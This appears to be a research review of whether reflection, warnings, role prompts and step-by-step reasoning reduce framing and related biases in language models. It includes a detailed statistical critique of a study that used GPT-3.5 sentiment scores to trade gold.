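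Testers also need to develop the review prompt on one set of events and measure the final result on another. If someone tries ten reminders on a set of headlines and reports the one with the smallest gap on those same headlines, part of its success will be luck. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, describes this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in preparing a test. It suggests setting aside 20 to 30% of items for the final evaluation. The guidance is for tests of what models can do, but the same reasoning applies to tests of bias.

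With four kinds of second pass and several prompts, some comparisons will look significant by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows how to compare several models in a single statistical model that treats the test questions as a random sample. The same approach would work here, with events in place of questions and a correction for the number of comparisons.

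### Why other improvements are indirect evidence

Accuracy can improve while the framing effect stays the same. Suppose the correct severity of an event is 3.0, and a model scores the neutral headline 3.6 and the alarming one 4.4. If a review lowers both scores by a point, to 2.6 and 3.4, the average error falls from 1.0 to 0.4, but the gap is still 0.8. Conversely, a model that gives every event a 5 has no framing gap but is usually wrong. The reference scores may also be biased. If the people who supplied them read the same alarming headlines, removing the bias from the model could make it look less accurate.

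Trading profit is an even less direct measure of the framing gap. It depends on price movements, trading costs and the rule that turns scores into trades. If a review makes a model slightly more optimistic about every headline, the rule will buy more often, which increases profit in a rising market whether or not the gap has changed. This is a concern for any back-test (a trial of a trading rule on past prices), including the one in the gold-news study, which reports that reflection removes framing effects. Removing a bias could even reduce profit, because if investors overreact to alarming headlines, a model that overreacts in the same way may better predict the next price move.

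A more bell-shaped spread of scores shows that fewer are extreme, but not which headlines received which scores. The same bell curve could come from a model that ignores wording or from one that gives all the high scores to alarming headlines. Compression, as in outcome B, can also gather scores around the middle. We also have no reason to expect the correct scores to form a bell curve, since the news may contain many minor events and a few disasters.

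To find out whether a review step has removed the effect of an emotional headline, the tester also has to run the version with a neutral headline. A model may write that it has set aside the emotional language and still score the event higher than it would have under the neutral headline. Even a persuasive explanation is weak evidence, because a model can produce one for either score. GPT-5, for example, gave sensible-looking reasons for contradictory verdicts on the same chatbot reply. Kaplan similarly points out that when a model is asked whether its behaviour has changed, the parameters that may have changed also produce the answer.

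## Did rethinking remove the framing effect in the gold-news study?

There is no good evidence that rethinking removed the framing effect. In *Can ChatGPT Overcome Behavioral Biases in the Financial Sector?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-turbo, a now long-superseded OpenAI model, score Chinese news about gold and then reconsider its scores. The reconsidered scores earned the most in simulated trading, and they concluded that their method "effectively overcomes the framing effect". But they never compared two wordings of the same news, so they did not measure a framing effect before or after the model reconsidered. The extra profit has several other possible explanations.

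### Classify, score, rethink

In Liu and colleagues' Classify-and-Rethink method, the model first sorts a news item into a category, such as geopolitical events, central bank policy, or gold supply and demand. It then scores the item from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with higher scores for news that favours a higher gold price. Next, the researchers ask it whether the score is reasonable from the perspective of the long-term trend, and it revises the score if necessary. They compared this method with a One-Step prompt for the score alone and a Classify prompt without the review.

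They added the review because they think investors pay too much attention to recent and sensational news. They expect a model that scores each item as it comes to react like an ordinary, poorly informed investor, and they hope a long-term view will stop it from repeating the market's mood.

This is closer to overreaction than to framing, if framing means a response to wording. A model could overreact to a stock market crash however the headline describes it. Taking a long-term view might then correct the model's overreaction without narrowing the gap between its responses to calm and alarming headlines.

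The study's own illustration of framing has a similar problem, because it compares answers to two questions with different facts. Asked whether a fund that lost money in one year would recover the next, more people expected a recovery, and so did the language model. Both also preferred a fund with five years of small profits to one with four years of large profits and then a loss. These answers are consistent, since someone can expect a losing fund to recover and still prefer a steadier one.

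### What the trading simulation found

Liu and colleagues ran their back-test, a simulation of trading on past prices, with the Shanghai Gold Exchange's daily closing prices from January 2, 2018 to June 13, 2023. The simulated trader had either all its money in gold or none, and switched when the average score of recent news items crossed a threshold.

They report each strategy's total return and its Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk:

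$$S = \frac{\bar{r} - r_f}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the strategy's average return, $r_f$ is the return on a safe asset, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the strategy's returns, which measures how much they vary. If a strategy earns 9% a year on average, the safe asset earns 2% and the standard deviation is 10%, the ratio is 0.7. With a standard deviation of 7%, it would be 1.0.

| Strategy | Items averaged | Buys gold when the average score is | Return | Sharpe ratio |
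|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | – | – | 63.53% | 0.811 |
| One-Step | 5 | Low | 63.44% | 0.902 |
| Classify | 5 | Low | 73.41% | 1.019 |
| Classify-and-Rethink | 20 | High | 80.35% | 1.071 |

Over almost five and a half years, these returns work out at about 9.5% a year for buy-and-hold and One-Step, 10.6% for Classify and 11.4% for Classify-and-Rethink. One-Step earned the same as buy-and-hold but has a higher Sharpe ratio, probably because a trader's returns vary less when they are sometimes out of gold.

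### Betting against the score

The biggest problem for the study's conclusion is the change in trading rule shown in the table's third column. In the One-Step and Classify strategies, the trader buys gold when the average score is below the threshold, meaning the news looks bad for gold, and sells when it is above. After the rethinking step, the trader does the opposite. The number of news items in the average also rises from 5 to 20.

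Suppose the average score is −0.4 over both the last 5 and the last 20 items, and the threshold is 0. The One-Step and Classify strategies would hold gold, while the Classify-and-Rethink strategy would not. The strategies could therefore have earned very different returns even if all three prompts had produced identical scores.

Liu and colleagues reason that the model's first score contains the same bias as ordinary investors' reactions, so the market has probably moved too far in the direction of the score, and a trader can profit by going the other way. Once the model has reviewed its score, they assume that it has eliminated the bias or can even exploit it, so the trader follows the score. "Reversing" the framing effect in the first two strategies therefore means reversing the trade while leaving the biased score unchanged. The last trading rule is based on the assumption that rethinking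 removes the bias, so profit from that rule is weak evidence that it does.

The reversed rule also makes the Classify strategy's success puzzling. Liu and colleagues consider the Classify scores more reasonable than the One-Step scores, but the strategy bets against its scores and earned 10 percentage points more than the One-Step strategy. If classification had made the scores better forecasts of the gold price, betting against them should have become less profitable. Classification could instead have made the model better at imitating the investors whose mistakes the trader exploits, but that would mean it made the scores more biased.

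The threshold could matter as much as any of this, but Liu and colleagues don't report it. They do report that most One-Step scores were strongly negative. If the threshold was near zero, a trader who buys on low scores would have held gold most of the time, which may be why the strategy's return almost exactly matches buy-and-hold.

Two more back-tests would have helped to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the trading rule. In one, the trader would follow the Classify scores using the 20-item average. In the other, the trader would bet against the reconsidered scores using the 5-item average. Liu and colleagues already had the scores needed for both. Even these back-tests would compare the scores as forecasts rather than test for framing.

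### Rethinking without classification

Liu and colleagues also tried the review without the classification step, and the return fell to 42%. With this test, they had a result for every combination of the two steps.

| | Without rethinking | With rethinking |
|---|---|---|
| Without classification | 63.44% | 42% |
| With classification | 73.41% | 80.35% |

They conclude that classification is crucial, but the 42% is at least as much of a problem for rethinking. If reconsidering a score generally removed bias, and removing bias raised profits, the return should have been higher with rethinking in both rows. Instead, it was 21 points lower with rethinking when there was no classification, and 7 points higher when there was. The trading rule presumably changed between the columns here too, so neither difference measures the effect of rethinking alone.

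In a further check, random trading at the same frequency earned between 20% and 40%. These returns are low because gold rose by 63.5% over the period, so being out of the market usually meant missing gains. Someone who held gold at random half the time would expect to earn roughly 28%. Rethinking without classification therefore did little better than random trading.

The full method's 80.35% is far above the random range, which is the strongest evidence in its favour. The comparison would be fairer if the random traders had held gold for the same share of the time as the method did. In a rising market, a rule that rarely sells has an advantage over one that is out of gold half the time, even if its timing is no better.

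### Costs and chance

The back-test ignores transaction costs. Liu and colleagues mention 30 sales, apparently by the full method. With that many sales, the method's lead over buy-and-hold would disappear if buying and later selling cost a total of about 0.33% of the money invested each time. Large traders may pay less, but small investors could easily pay more.

The gold-news study also doesn't report how uncertain its results are. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, as *The bias of IID resampled backtests for rolling-window mean-variance portfolios* (2025) explains. For an annual ratio estimated over $T$ years, it is roughly $1/\sqrt{T}$. This agrees with *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019; PnL means profit and loss), which says it takes 43 years of data to establish with 99.9% confidence that the performance of a strategy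 with a ratio of 0.5 isn't noise.

For the gold study, $T$ is about 5.4, so each ratio has a standard error of about 0.43, assuming that the published ratios are annual. The strategies all trade the same metal, so their errors partly cancel out in a comparison. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two strategies' returns, the standard error of the difference is roughly

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{T}}$$

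A strategy that holds gold about two-thirds of the time, at moments unrelated to the price, would have a correlation of about 0.8 with buy-and-hold. With that correlation, the standard error of the lead over buy-and-hold is 0.27. The full method's lead is 0.26, so it could easily be luck.

The difference that matters for the review step, between Classify and Classify-and-Rethink, is only 0.052. That would be at least two standard errors only if the two strategies' returns had a correlation above 0.998. They can't have been that similar, since Liu and colleagues point out that Classify missed a rapid rise in the gold price that Classify-and-Rethink caught.

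Choosing among several rules is another source of error. With five and a half years of data, the best of ten unrelated strategies with no skill would have a Sharpe ratio of about 0.66 on average. We don't know how many thresholds, averaging windows or prompts Liu and colleagues tried, or whether they chose them before seeing the returns.

In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that read company news could predict stock returns. They fixed their analysis before seeing prices from the final period, January to July 2026. Some trading conditions they had selected on earlier data had Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8 in back-tests but failed in the final period. The daily correlation between their own model's readings and stock moves fell from 0.065 in the last validation quarter to 0.020 in the final period, which was no longer statistically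 significant. None of the strategies they had registered in advance survived trading costs and a correction for the number of rules tried.

### What the model may have remembered

The scores may also have look-ahead bias, because the model's training data may have included text about what later happened to the gold price. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page gives a knowledge cutoff of September 1, 2021, and about two-thirds of the test period falls before that date. The score for a 2019 news item, for example, may reflect text from 2020 that no trader could have read in 2019.

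Glasserman and Lin (2023) studied the problem in the same model, GPT-3.5, in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*. They asked it whether headlines were good or bad for a company's stock, once with the company's name and once with "Blahblahblah" in its place. Within the model's training period, trading on its answers earned more when the headlines were anonymous. Average daily returns were 0.31% compared with 0.25% in one set of headlines, and 0.14% compared with 0.11% in the other, though only the second difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. If the model was recalling what happened to each company, the original headlines should have led to higher returns.

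Glasserman and Lin attribute this to what they call a distraction effect, in which a model's general knowledge about a company interferes with how it interprets a headline. For example, GPT-3.5 judged Pfizer's plan to buy Allergan bad for Allergan's stock, but called it good news when the name was hidden. The stock rose 6% at first. Six months later the deal had collapsed and the stock was down 15%, which may have been in the model's training data.

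A model's memory can raise or lower back-test profits, and in the gold study the direction depends partly on the trading rule. If the model has memorized that gold rose after an event, it may give the news a high score. The One-Step and Classify strategies would sell on that score, while the Classify-and-Rethink strategy would buy. Accurate memory would then lower the returns of the first two strategies and raise the return of the third, even if rethinking had no effect.

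Asking for a long-term view might make this worse, because the model could have learned the long-term trend. The Allergan example suggests how this could happen, since GPT-3.5's answer with the name visible was wrong about the next day but right about the next six months. Liu and colleagues did not check for either problem.

Later studies found that memory is hard to suppress. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked it to predict whether quarterly economic growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 98% of the time for the years it was supposed to ignore, but only 40% of the time for dates after its training data ended. They warn that memory can also distort sentiment scores. For example, a model trained on text about the 2008 crash may score an optimistic housing article from 2007 as negative.

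Removing names doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Dehkordi and colleagues hid the identity of companies in the news, commercial models still picked the right company from four options 62 to 74% of the time, compared with a baseline of 28%. Gold news would be even harder to disguise, because there is only one asset to guess and the events often reveal the date.

A more direct check is to ask the model what happened without showing it any news. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama 3.3 70B only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the stock rose or fell that day. For Kodak on July 29, 2020, when the stock soared after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. Across their sample, the model's readings of headlines predicted returns better where it was more likely to name a direction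 from memory. That advantage disappeared for dates after its training data ended. Asking GPT-3.5 the same question about the price of gold on each day of the test would have shown how much it remembered.

Estimates of how much look-ahead bias inflates profits vary. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a series of small models on data ending in successive years, then used them to trade on company headlines. The Sharpe ratio was 3.20 when each headline went to a model trained only on earlier data, and 3.65 when a model trained on data through 2024 scored them all. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) reports only a modest bias in a similar test. But the gold study's conclusion depends on small differences. Adding the review to Classify raised the Sharpe ratio by 5%, which is less than the 14% difference in *DatedGPT*.

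Researchers can avoid the problem by testing a model only on news from after its training data ends, as *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* does with GPT-4o mini. Liu and colleagues could have made their test cleaner by reporting its last 21 months separately, although less than two years of trading is too little to distinguish strategies this similar.

### The paper's own example

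Liu and colleagues print the model's responses to one news item from 2018. The item reports a "crazy sell-off" in US stocks, a surge in the "panic index" and a slight rebound in gold. It then says that Robert Mueller, who leads the investigation of Russian interference in the US election, will probably lose his job.

With the One-Step prompt, the model scored the news item −0.8, on the grounds that developments in the Russia investigation might reduce demand for gold. Liu and colleagues reasonably find this unconvincing. With the Classify prompt, the model scored the item 0.5, because falling stocks may send investors to gold as a safe asset. But it classified the item under gold supply and demand instead of the available category for currency and stock market movements.

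The model then raised the score to 0.7 on review, but its explanation was contradictory. It wrote that 0.5 "may be too optimistic" and needed adjusting, but then adjusted it upwards. It also wrote that the article doesn't mention factors such as stock market movements, then cited the stock market sell-off as its reason for the higher score. It described the result as "only a short-term forecast", although Liu and colleagues had asked for a long-term view.

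They acknowledge that they expected the review to go against the first score and that it gave a more positive one instead. They still present the example as one where rethinking helped the model avoid the framing effect. Of the 1.5-point difference between the first and last scores, 1.3 points came from the change to the Classify prompt, before any review.

The example doesn't show how much the wording mattered, because Liu and colleagues did not score a calmer version, such as one in which US stocks "fell sharply" and a measure of expected volatility rose. The review could even have increased the effect of the wording here, since the reason given for raising the score was panic in the stock market.

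Under the trading rule, the −0.8 that Liu and colleagues reject counts towards buying gold in the One-Step strategy, and the 0.7 they prefer also counts towards buying it in the Classify-and-Rethink strategy. The 0.5, which they consider much better reasoned than the −0.8, counts towards selling.

### What the study can support, and whether anyone has repeated it

Liu and colleagues found that, in one historical period and before costs, their full procedure earned more than holding gold and more than random trading. They also found that the model's scores changed a good deal with the prompt. The full procedure's scores roughly formed a bell curve, while the Classify scores clustered at the two extremes, but scores can form a bell curve whatever the size of the framing gap.

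The gold-news study's closest test of wording compared prompts in Chinese and English, and the scores typically differed by less than 0.1 points. This is some evidence that the language of the instructions has little effect, but the study didn't test how the model responds to a calm or an alarming account of the same event.

No one seems to have published a replication or extension of Classify-and-Rethink. Later work on similar problems in finance has mostly used other methods. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) tests prompts that tell a model to act as a rational investor or remind it of the biases described by prospect theory, and *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) retrains models to stop them from extrapolating recent price trends.

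The closest later evidence on extra thinking comes from *Reasoning or Overthinking* (Vamvourellis, 2025), which compared models' ratings of financial sentences with those of human experts. Reasoning did not improve agreement, whether it was prompted or built into the model, and GPT-4o did best when it answered without reasoning first. This evidence bears only indirectly on rethinking, because the study did not measure framing gaps or have models review scores they had already given.

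An exact repeat of the gold study is probably no longer possible. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5-turbo, and the companies that supplied the news and prices did not let Liu and colleagues share them. But Liu and colleagues offer to share their code and generated data on request. If those data include the original scores, someone who buys the price data could still run the two missing back-tests, add trading costs and look separately at the months after September 2021. A test of the framing effect itself would need new headlines and a current model.

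## Do reflection prompts and longer reasoning reduce bias in controlled tests?

Reflection prompts and longer reasoning reduce some biases in some models, but there is little evidence that they reduce framing effects. The best result comes from step-by-step reasoning about number comparisons, where the model can work out a right answer. No one seems to have published a test of a review step on matched news headlines. In the closest test, which used questions about stereotypes, revising the answers reduced the average bias but didn't reliably narrow the gap between two wordings.

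### Four different instructions

Researchers use "reflection" and "debiasing" for several instructions that ask a model to do different things. The examples in this table are simplified.

| Instruction | Example | Evidence on framing itself |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsider | "Check your answer for bias and revise it" | One close test, on stereotypes, with mixed results |
| Beware of this bias | "Answer while being aware of the framing effect" | One test that included a framing pair, where a long warning did harm |
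| Take this role | "You are a rational investor" | A gain of about 4 percentage points in the same test |
| Reason step by step | "Explain your reasoning, then answer" | Far fewer errors on number comparisons, but no clear benefit on most other tasks |

The rethinking step in the gold-news study asked the model to reconsider, so a good result for one of the other three instructions would be weak support for that step.

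### A general request to self-reflect

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, tested a general reflection prompt and two other remedies. Their judges were two reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller version built on Llama 3.3 70B) and three ordinary ones (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3). In four preference datasets, the judge chose the better of two answers, and its accuracy was how often its choice matched the dataset's label. Four factual datasets had ten-option questions on math, chemistry, history and psychology.

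They tried to bias the judges in four ways:

- Bandwagon: the prompt falsely says that most people favour a wrong answer.
- Authority: the prompt credits a wrong answer to an expert or a reference.
- Position: the right answer moves to a different place in the list.
- Distraction: the prompt adds an irrelevant remark about one answer, such as "Answer A will go hiking this weekend".

These biases are related to framing but differ from it because none involves stating the same facts in different words. The first two are closer to the false analyst ratings that Hu and Zhao put at the top of financial reports.

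Using a reasoning model did not prevent bias on preference questions. On one dataset, the false majority opinion cut DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 73% to 37%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 76% to 65%. On factual questions, the false majority opinion lowered the five models' average accuracy by at most 4 points. False authority lowered average accuracy by 11 to 17 points on factual questions but did little harm on preference questions.

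Wang and colleagues used a reflection prompt to instruct the model to "self-reflect on your reasoning process and check whether you are biased", and to adjust its reasoning if so, without mentioning any particular bias. They put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before its task, so the model never reviewed a finished answer. A second, targeted prompt gave advice on each of the four biases, such as to make up its own mind before looking at what others think. The third remedy was a set of five worked examples for each bias.

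They tested the remedies on one preference dataset and on the chemistry questions. This table averages their published results by type of model and shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the prompt still contained the false majority or false authority.

| Test | Models | Self-reflection | Targeted advice | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon, preference | Ordinary | +8 | +22 | +28 |
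| | Reasoning | +12 | +15 | +24 |
| Bandwagon, chemistry | Ordinary | +8 | −4 | +8 |
| | Reasoning | +8 | +2 | −3 |
| Authority, preference | Ordinary | +1 | +1 | +14 |
| | Reasoning | 0 | +3 | +12 |
| Authority, chemistry | Ordinary | +16 | +14 | +20 |
| | Reasoning | +16 | +14 | 0 |

Worked examples did best on preference questions. On chemistry, self-reflection was the only remedy that helped both types of model in both tests. Wang and colleagues conclude that self-reflection is particularly effective for reasoning models, but these averages barely support that, because reasoning models gained more from it than the other type did in only one of the four tests, by 4 points.

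The chemistry gains may not come from reduced bias. Average accuracy on chemistry was 50% both with and without the false majority opinion, and self-reflection then raised it to 58%. The prompt may have made the models answer more carefully in general. Testing this would require giving the models the reflection prompt without the false opinion, which the study did not do.

The results also look noisy. GPT-4o's accuracy on clean chemistry questions is 53% in the bandwagon test and 30% in the distraction test, perhaps because the questions differed. Gains of a few points are hard to trust when baseline accuracy varies that much between tests.

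Position bias is a better check because it can be measured as a gap, much like a framing effect. On the preference dataset, average accuracy was 70% when the right answer came first and 74% when it came second. With the reflection prompt, accuracy was 69% and 78%, so the gap grew from 4 points to 9. On chemistry, the gap between first and last place grew from 8 points to 10. These changes could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that reflection reduced the bias, even though average accuracy went up.

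Text that merely sounds reflective can itself cause bias. When Wang and colleagues inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two answers, the DeepSeek models chose the second answer more often. The researchers suggest that these models learned from examples in which long reasoning precedes a final answer, so they treat whatever comes later as better considered.

### Revising answers to matched questions

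*DeFrame* comes closest to testing a review step on matched frames. Its short scenarios describe two people from different social groups but leave out the information needed to answer a question about them, so the right answer is always "unknown". Each scenario comes with a negatively worded question and a neutral or positive one. The bias score is above zero when the model's answers follow the stereotype, and the framing gap is the score under the neutral or positive wording minus the score under the negative wording.

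The study is named after a method with several stages, which one experiment added one at a time. In the first stage, the model only revised its initial answer. This table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Category | Average bias, before → after | Framing gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Disability | 7.0 → 1.5 | −12.3 → +2.1 |
| Gender | 4.8 → 0.3 | −3.9 → −5.1 |
| Race and ethnicity | 2.1 → 0.1 | −6.0 → −1.0 |

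Judged by average bias, revision was a success in all three categories. The framing gap tells a different story for gender, where it widened. If $b$ is the average bias and $G$ the gap, the scores under the two wordings are

$$b + \tfrac{1}{2}G \quad \text{and} \quad b - \tfrac{1}{2}G$$

Before revision, the bias scores were 2.8 for the positive wording and 6.7 for the negative one. Afterwards they were −2.3 and 2.8. The model now leans against the stereotype under the positive wording and towards it under the negative one, so averaging the two scores gives a result close to zero and hides the remaining bias.

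The disability gap changed sign, a small over-correction, but the result was still much better than before. On a separate test that counted harmful replies to stereotyped requests, revision narrowed the gap only from 3.1 to 2.4 points. According to the study, only the full method reduced framing gaps consistently across four models. That method also has the model consider the opposite wording, so its success isn't evidence that reflection alone works.

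*DeFrame* also compares prompts from earlier work that tell the model to be fair, take the role of an unbiased person, reason step by step or refine its own answer. All of them reduced the average gap on the stereotype questions. On yes/no decisions about people, like those in applicant screening, they sometimes reduced the gap and sometimes widened it.

This evidence is limited because the main experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and asked about fairness rather than the severity of an event. The experiment also had no control in which models answered a second time without being asked to revise, so some of the change could come from answering twice. Even so, it is the only test here in which a model revised its own answers to both versions of a question, and revising did not reliably remove the framing effect.

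### Warnings about a named bias

In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024) began prompts with a warning borrowed from research with crowd workers, such as "Please answer the following question while being aware of order bias." GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers to 50 questions, with 12,000 comparisons for each of six biases, which did not include framing.

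The warning helped most with the bandwagon effect. Each pair appeared twice, once with a claim that most people preferred the first answer and once with the same claim about the second. GPT-3.5 chose the supposedly preferred answer both times in 52% of pairs without the warning and 26% with it. For GPT-4, the warning reduced the rate from 21% to 14%. Asking the models for a reason also helped, but less, with rates of 37% for GPT-3.5 and 17% for GPT-4.

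GPT-3.5's improvement is hard to interpret because its 26% could come from careful judgement or from guessing. A judge that picked answers at random would agree with the claim both times in 25% of pairs. GPT-4's 14% is more convincing because it is well below 25%.

Warnings about answer order had almost no effect. GPT-4 chose by position in 15.2% of pairs without the warning and 15.3% with it. GPT-3.5's preference for longer answers grew slightly when the prompt included a warning about it. Warnings may work better against the bandwagon effect because the model can ignore the sentence that causes it, which isn't possible with answer order. Loaded wording is more like answer order, since a model can't ignore the words that describe the event.

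Wang and colleagues' test of targeted advice is the closest thing to a replication with newer models. When the prompt included a false majority opinion, the advice raised average accuracy by 19 points on preference questions but lowered it by 2 points on chemistry questions.

Naming the framing effect in a prompt could make it stronger. When Bose named the classic experiment in the prompt, gpt-oss-120B showed a large framing effect that was almost absent otherwise. Bose did not ask the model to avoid the effect, so this isn't a test of a warning. But a warning also has to mention the bias, and the model may respond more to the mention than to the request to avoid it.

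### Playing a rational investor

*Behavioral Economics of AI* tests both assigning a model a role and giving it a long warning. The study put 16 questions from psychology experiments to twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all from 2024 or earlier, and collected 100 answers per question from each model. Six questions were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten were about beliefs, such as probability estimates. The study classified each answer as rational, human-like (the mistake most people make) or neither.

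The first question has two versions that frame the same choice differently. In the first version, a person has received $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, the person has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the choice is between a certain total of $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. People tend to take the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

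GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs, and Llama 3 70B did so in none. The prompt contained both versions and an instruction to treat them separately. Putting both frames in one prompt therefore did not make the three models consistent, although the instruction may have discouraged them from comparing the two.

The role was a single sentence telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility, the standard economic theory of rational choice. It increased the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions, although the second result was only marginally significant. Casting the model as a real-world retail investor instead reduced the share of rational answers on preference questions by 3.9 points.

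Two longer prompts added more help to the rational-investor sentence. The study tested them on three questions based on prospect theory, including the framing pair.

| Prompt | Compared with | Change in rational answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rational investor | No role | +4.0 points |
| Rational investor and a four-step procedure | Rational investor alone | −9.9 points, not significant |
| Rational investor and a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings | Rational investor alone | −28.7 points |

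In the procedure, the model was told to list the possible final amounts of wealth, work out the utility of each, weight it by its probability and add up the results. This didn't help, even though anyone who follows the procedure properly will answer both versions of the framing pair the same way, because the final amounts are the same. The summary described how people misjudge gambles and ended with an instruction to avoid these mistakes, but human-like answers became about 20 points more common.

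The study's explanation is information overload. Another possibility is that describing the mistakes in detail makes them more likely, which would fit what Bose found when naming the experiment. Replacing the summary with a long but irrelevant text would help to distinguish these explanations.

The study also tries to explain why the role works. Along with each choice, the models gave a confidence level and said whether their reasoning was more intuitive or more analytical. The rational-investor sentence made high confidence 6.6 points more common and analytical reasoning 11.4 points more common. Answers labelled analytical were 40 points more likely to be rational, other things being equal. Multiplying the last two figures gives

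$$0.114 \times 0.40 \approx 0.046$$

or 4.6 points, which is about the whole effect of the role. When the analysis took confidence and type of reasoning into account, the role's remaining effect was close to zero.

This is weaker evidence about the cause than it seems, because the answer format put the choice first and the type of reasoning last. The model had already chosen when it labeled its reasoning, so it may have used "analytical" because the answer looked rational rather than because it had reasoned analytically.

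The 4-point gain also measures consistency only indirectly. On the framing pair, the study counted a model as rational only if it took the sure option both times. A model that gambled both times would be unaffected by the wording but would not count as rational. Playing a rational investor could therefore raise the score by making models more cautious, and the study doesn't report the role's effect on the framing pair separately.

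Roles can have stronger effects and even reverse the framing effect. When Bose added a persona to the prompt that named the framing experiment, gpt-oss-120B's framing effect on the invented problem went from 0.79 to −0.46, so the model preferred the gamble when the options were worded as gains. A tester would have to check the size and direction of the effect for each role.

### Reasoning step by step

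An early test on financial news found that step-by-step reasoning helped the worst models but harmed the best. In *Are LLMs Rational Investors?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2024; a different Zhou from the first author of the Chinese headline study) varied only the company name in 24 news items, using 600 companies listed in China. Models scored each item from −10 to +10. If the name has no effect, every company should get the same score for the same news, so the researchers measured bias by the variance of the scores.

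| Model | Direct score | Reasoning first | Company name replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 0.7 |
| ChatGLM3-Turbo | 1.1 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| MiniCPM-2B | 1.4 | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| Xuanyuan2-6B | 14.0 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 28.1 | 12.7 | 12.7 |

When GLM-4 wrote out its reasoning, the variance of its scores rose from 0.6 to 5.4. This means that the typical difference from the average roughly tripled, from about 0.8 points to about 2.3. Zhou and colleagues attribute the increase to the longer output, which gives small differences more room to grow. Some of the extra variance may be random rather than a response to the company's name, and scoring the same company several times would show how much.

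Their study uses the term "framing effect" for a difference between answers to Chinese and English versions of investment choices. They tried their remedies only on the news scores. The result is most useful as a warning that a remedy tested on a badly biased model can make a less biased one worse.

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, tried to change how GPT-4 valued gambles. Telling it to be more or less averse to risk or loss had little effect on how it valued gains and an unexpected effect on how it valued losses. Step-by-step reasoning made no substantial difference. One worked example did change its behaviour, but when given two, one with a gain and one with a loss, it mixed them up. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the study measured attitudes to risk rather than framing gaps.

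*More or Less Wrong* has the strongest evidence that step-by-step reasoning reduces a framing effect. When models reasoned freely before answering the paper's number-comparison questions, the errors caused by framing words fell sharply, to below 30% in most cases.

Two details limit how far this result applies to scoring. The benefit was smaller when the model had to put its reasoning and answer into a fixed data format, as many scoring systems require. And the model can calculate the answer to each comparison, which it can't do for a severity rating.

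When a task involves no calculation, reasoning can strengthen a bias. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that step-by-step prompting made 18 of 23 models more sensitive to emotional manipulation. In the reasoning version of Qwen3, longer thinking correlated with more emotional words and more changed decisions. This doesn't prove that longer thinking caused the changes, since cases with stronger emotional content could lead to both.

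In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), by contrast, two reasoning models that had to apply rules, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, gave the same outcomes with and without an emotional story in each of the nine scenarios. The study found no sign that reasoning had changed how vulnerable the models were to these stories, so the rules may explain the result. A severity scale that defines each level might give some of the same protection, but the study didn't test that.

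Reasoning doesn't reliably remove simpler biases either. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimates how strongly an option's position affects choices in four small models. With step-by-step reasoning, the estimate rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3 8B it fell from 0.31 to −1.14, a stronger bias in the opposite direction. The bias also grew in the other two models.

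### Reasoning for longer

If reasoning reduces bias, as careful thought is supposed to in people, more reasoning should reduce it further. Kraishan tested this with 30 items from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases including framing. Reasoning models answered each item with thinking limits ranging from zero to 8,192 tokens (the pieces of words that models process). Each reasoning model had a non-reasoning counterpart, either a sibling model or the same model with thinking switched off.

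The bias score for an item is the change in the average answer as a share of the scale:

$$s = k\,\frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n-1}$$

Here $\mu_T$ and $\mu_C$ are the average answers with and without the biasing element, $n$ is the number of options, and $k$ is 1 or −1 depending on the direction of the bias expected in people. Kraishan used the absolute value of $s$ for the main comparisons, so the doubt over whether framing really shifted answers in the opposite direction in this study doesn't affect them.

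Averaged over the six biases, the reasoning models' bias scores were 0.031 higher than their counterparts', with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.074. Reasoning is therefore unlikely to have reduced bias much overall in these tests. It may have increased bias slightly, but the measure ignores sign, so random variation in a model's answers also raises its score.

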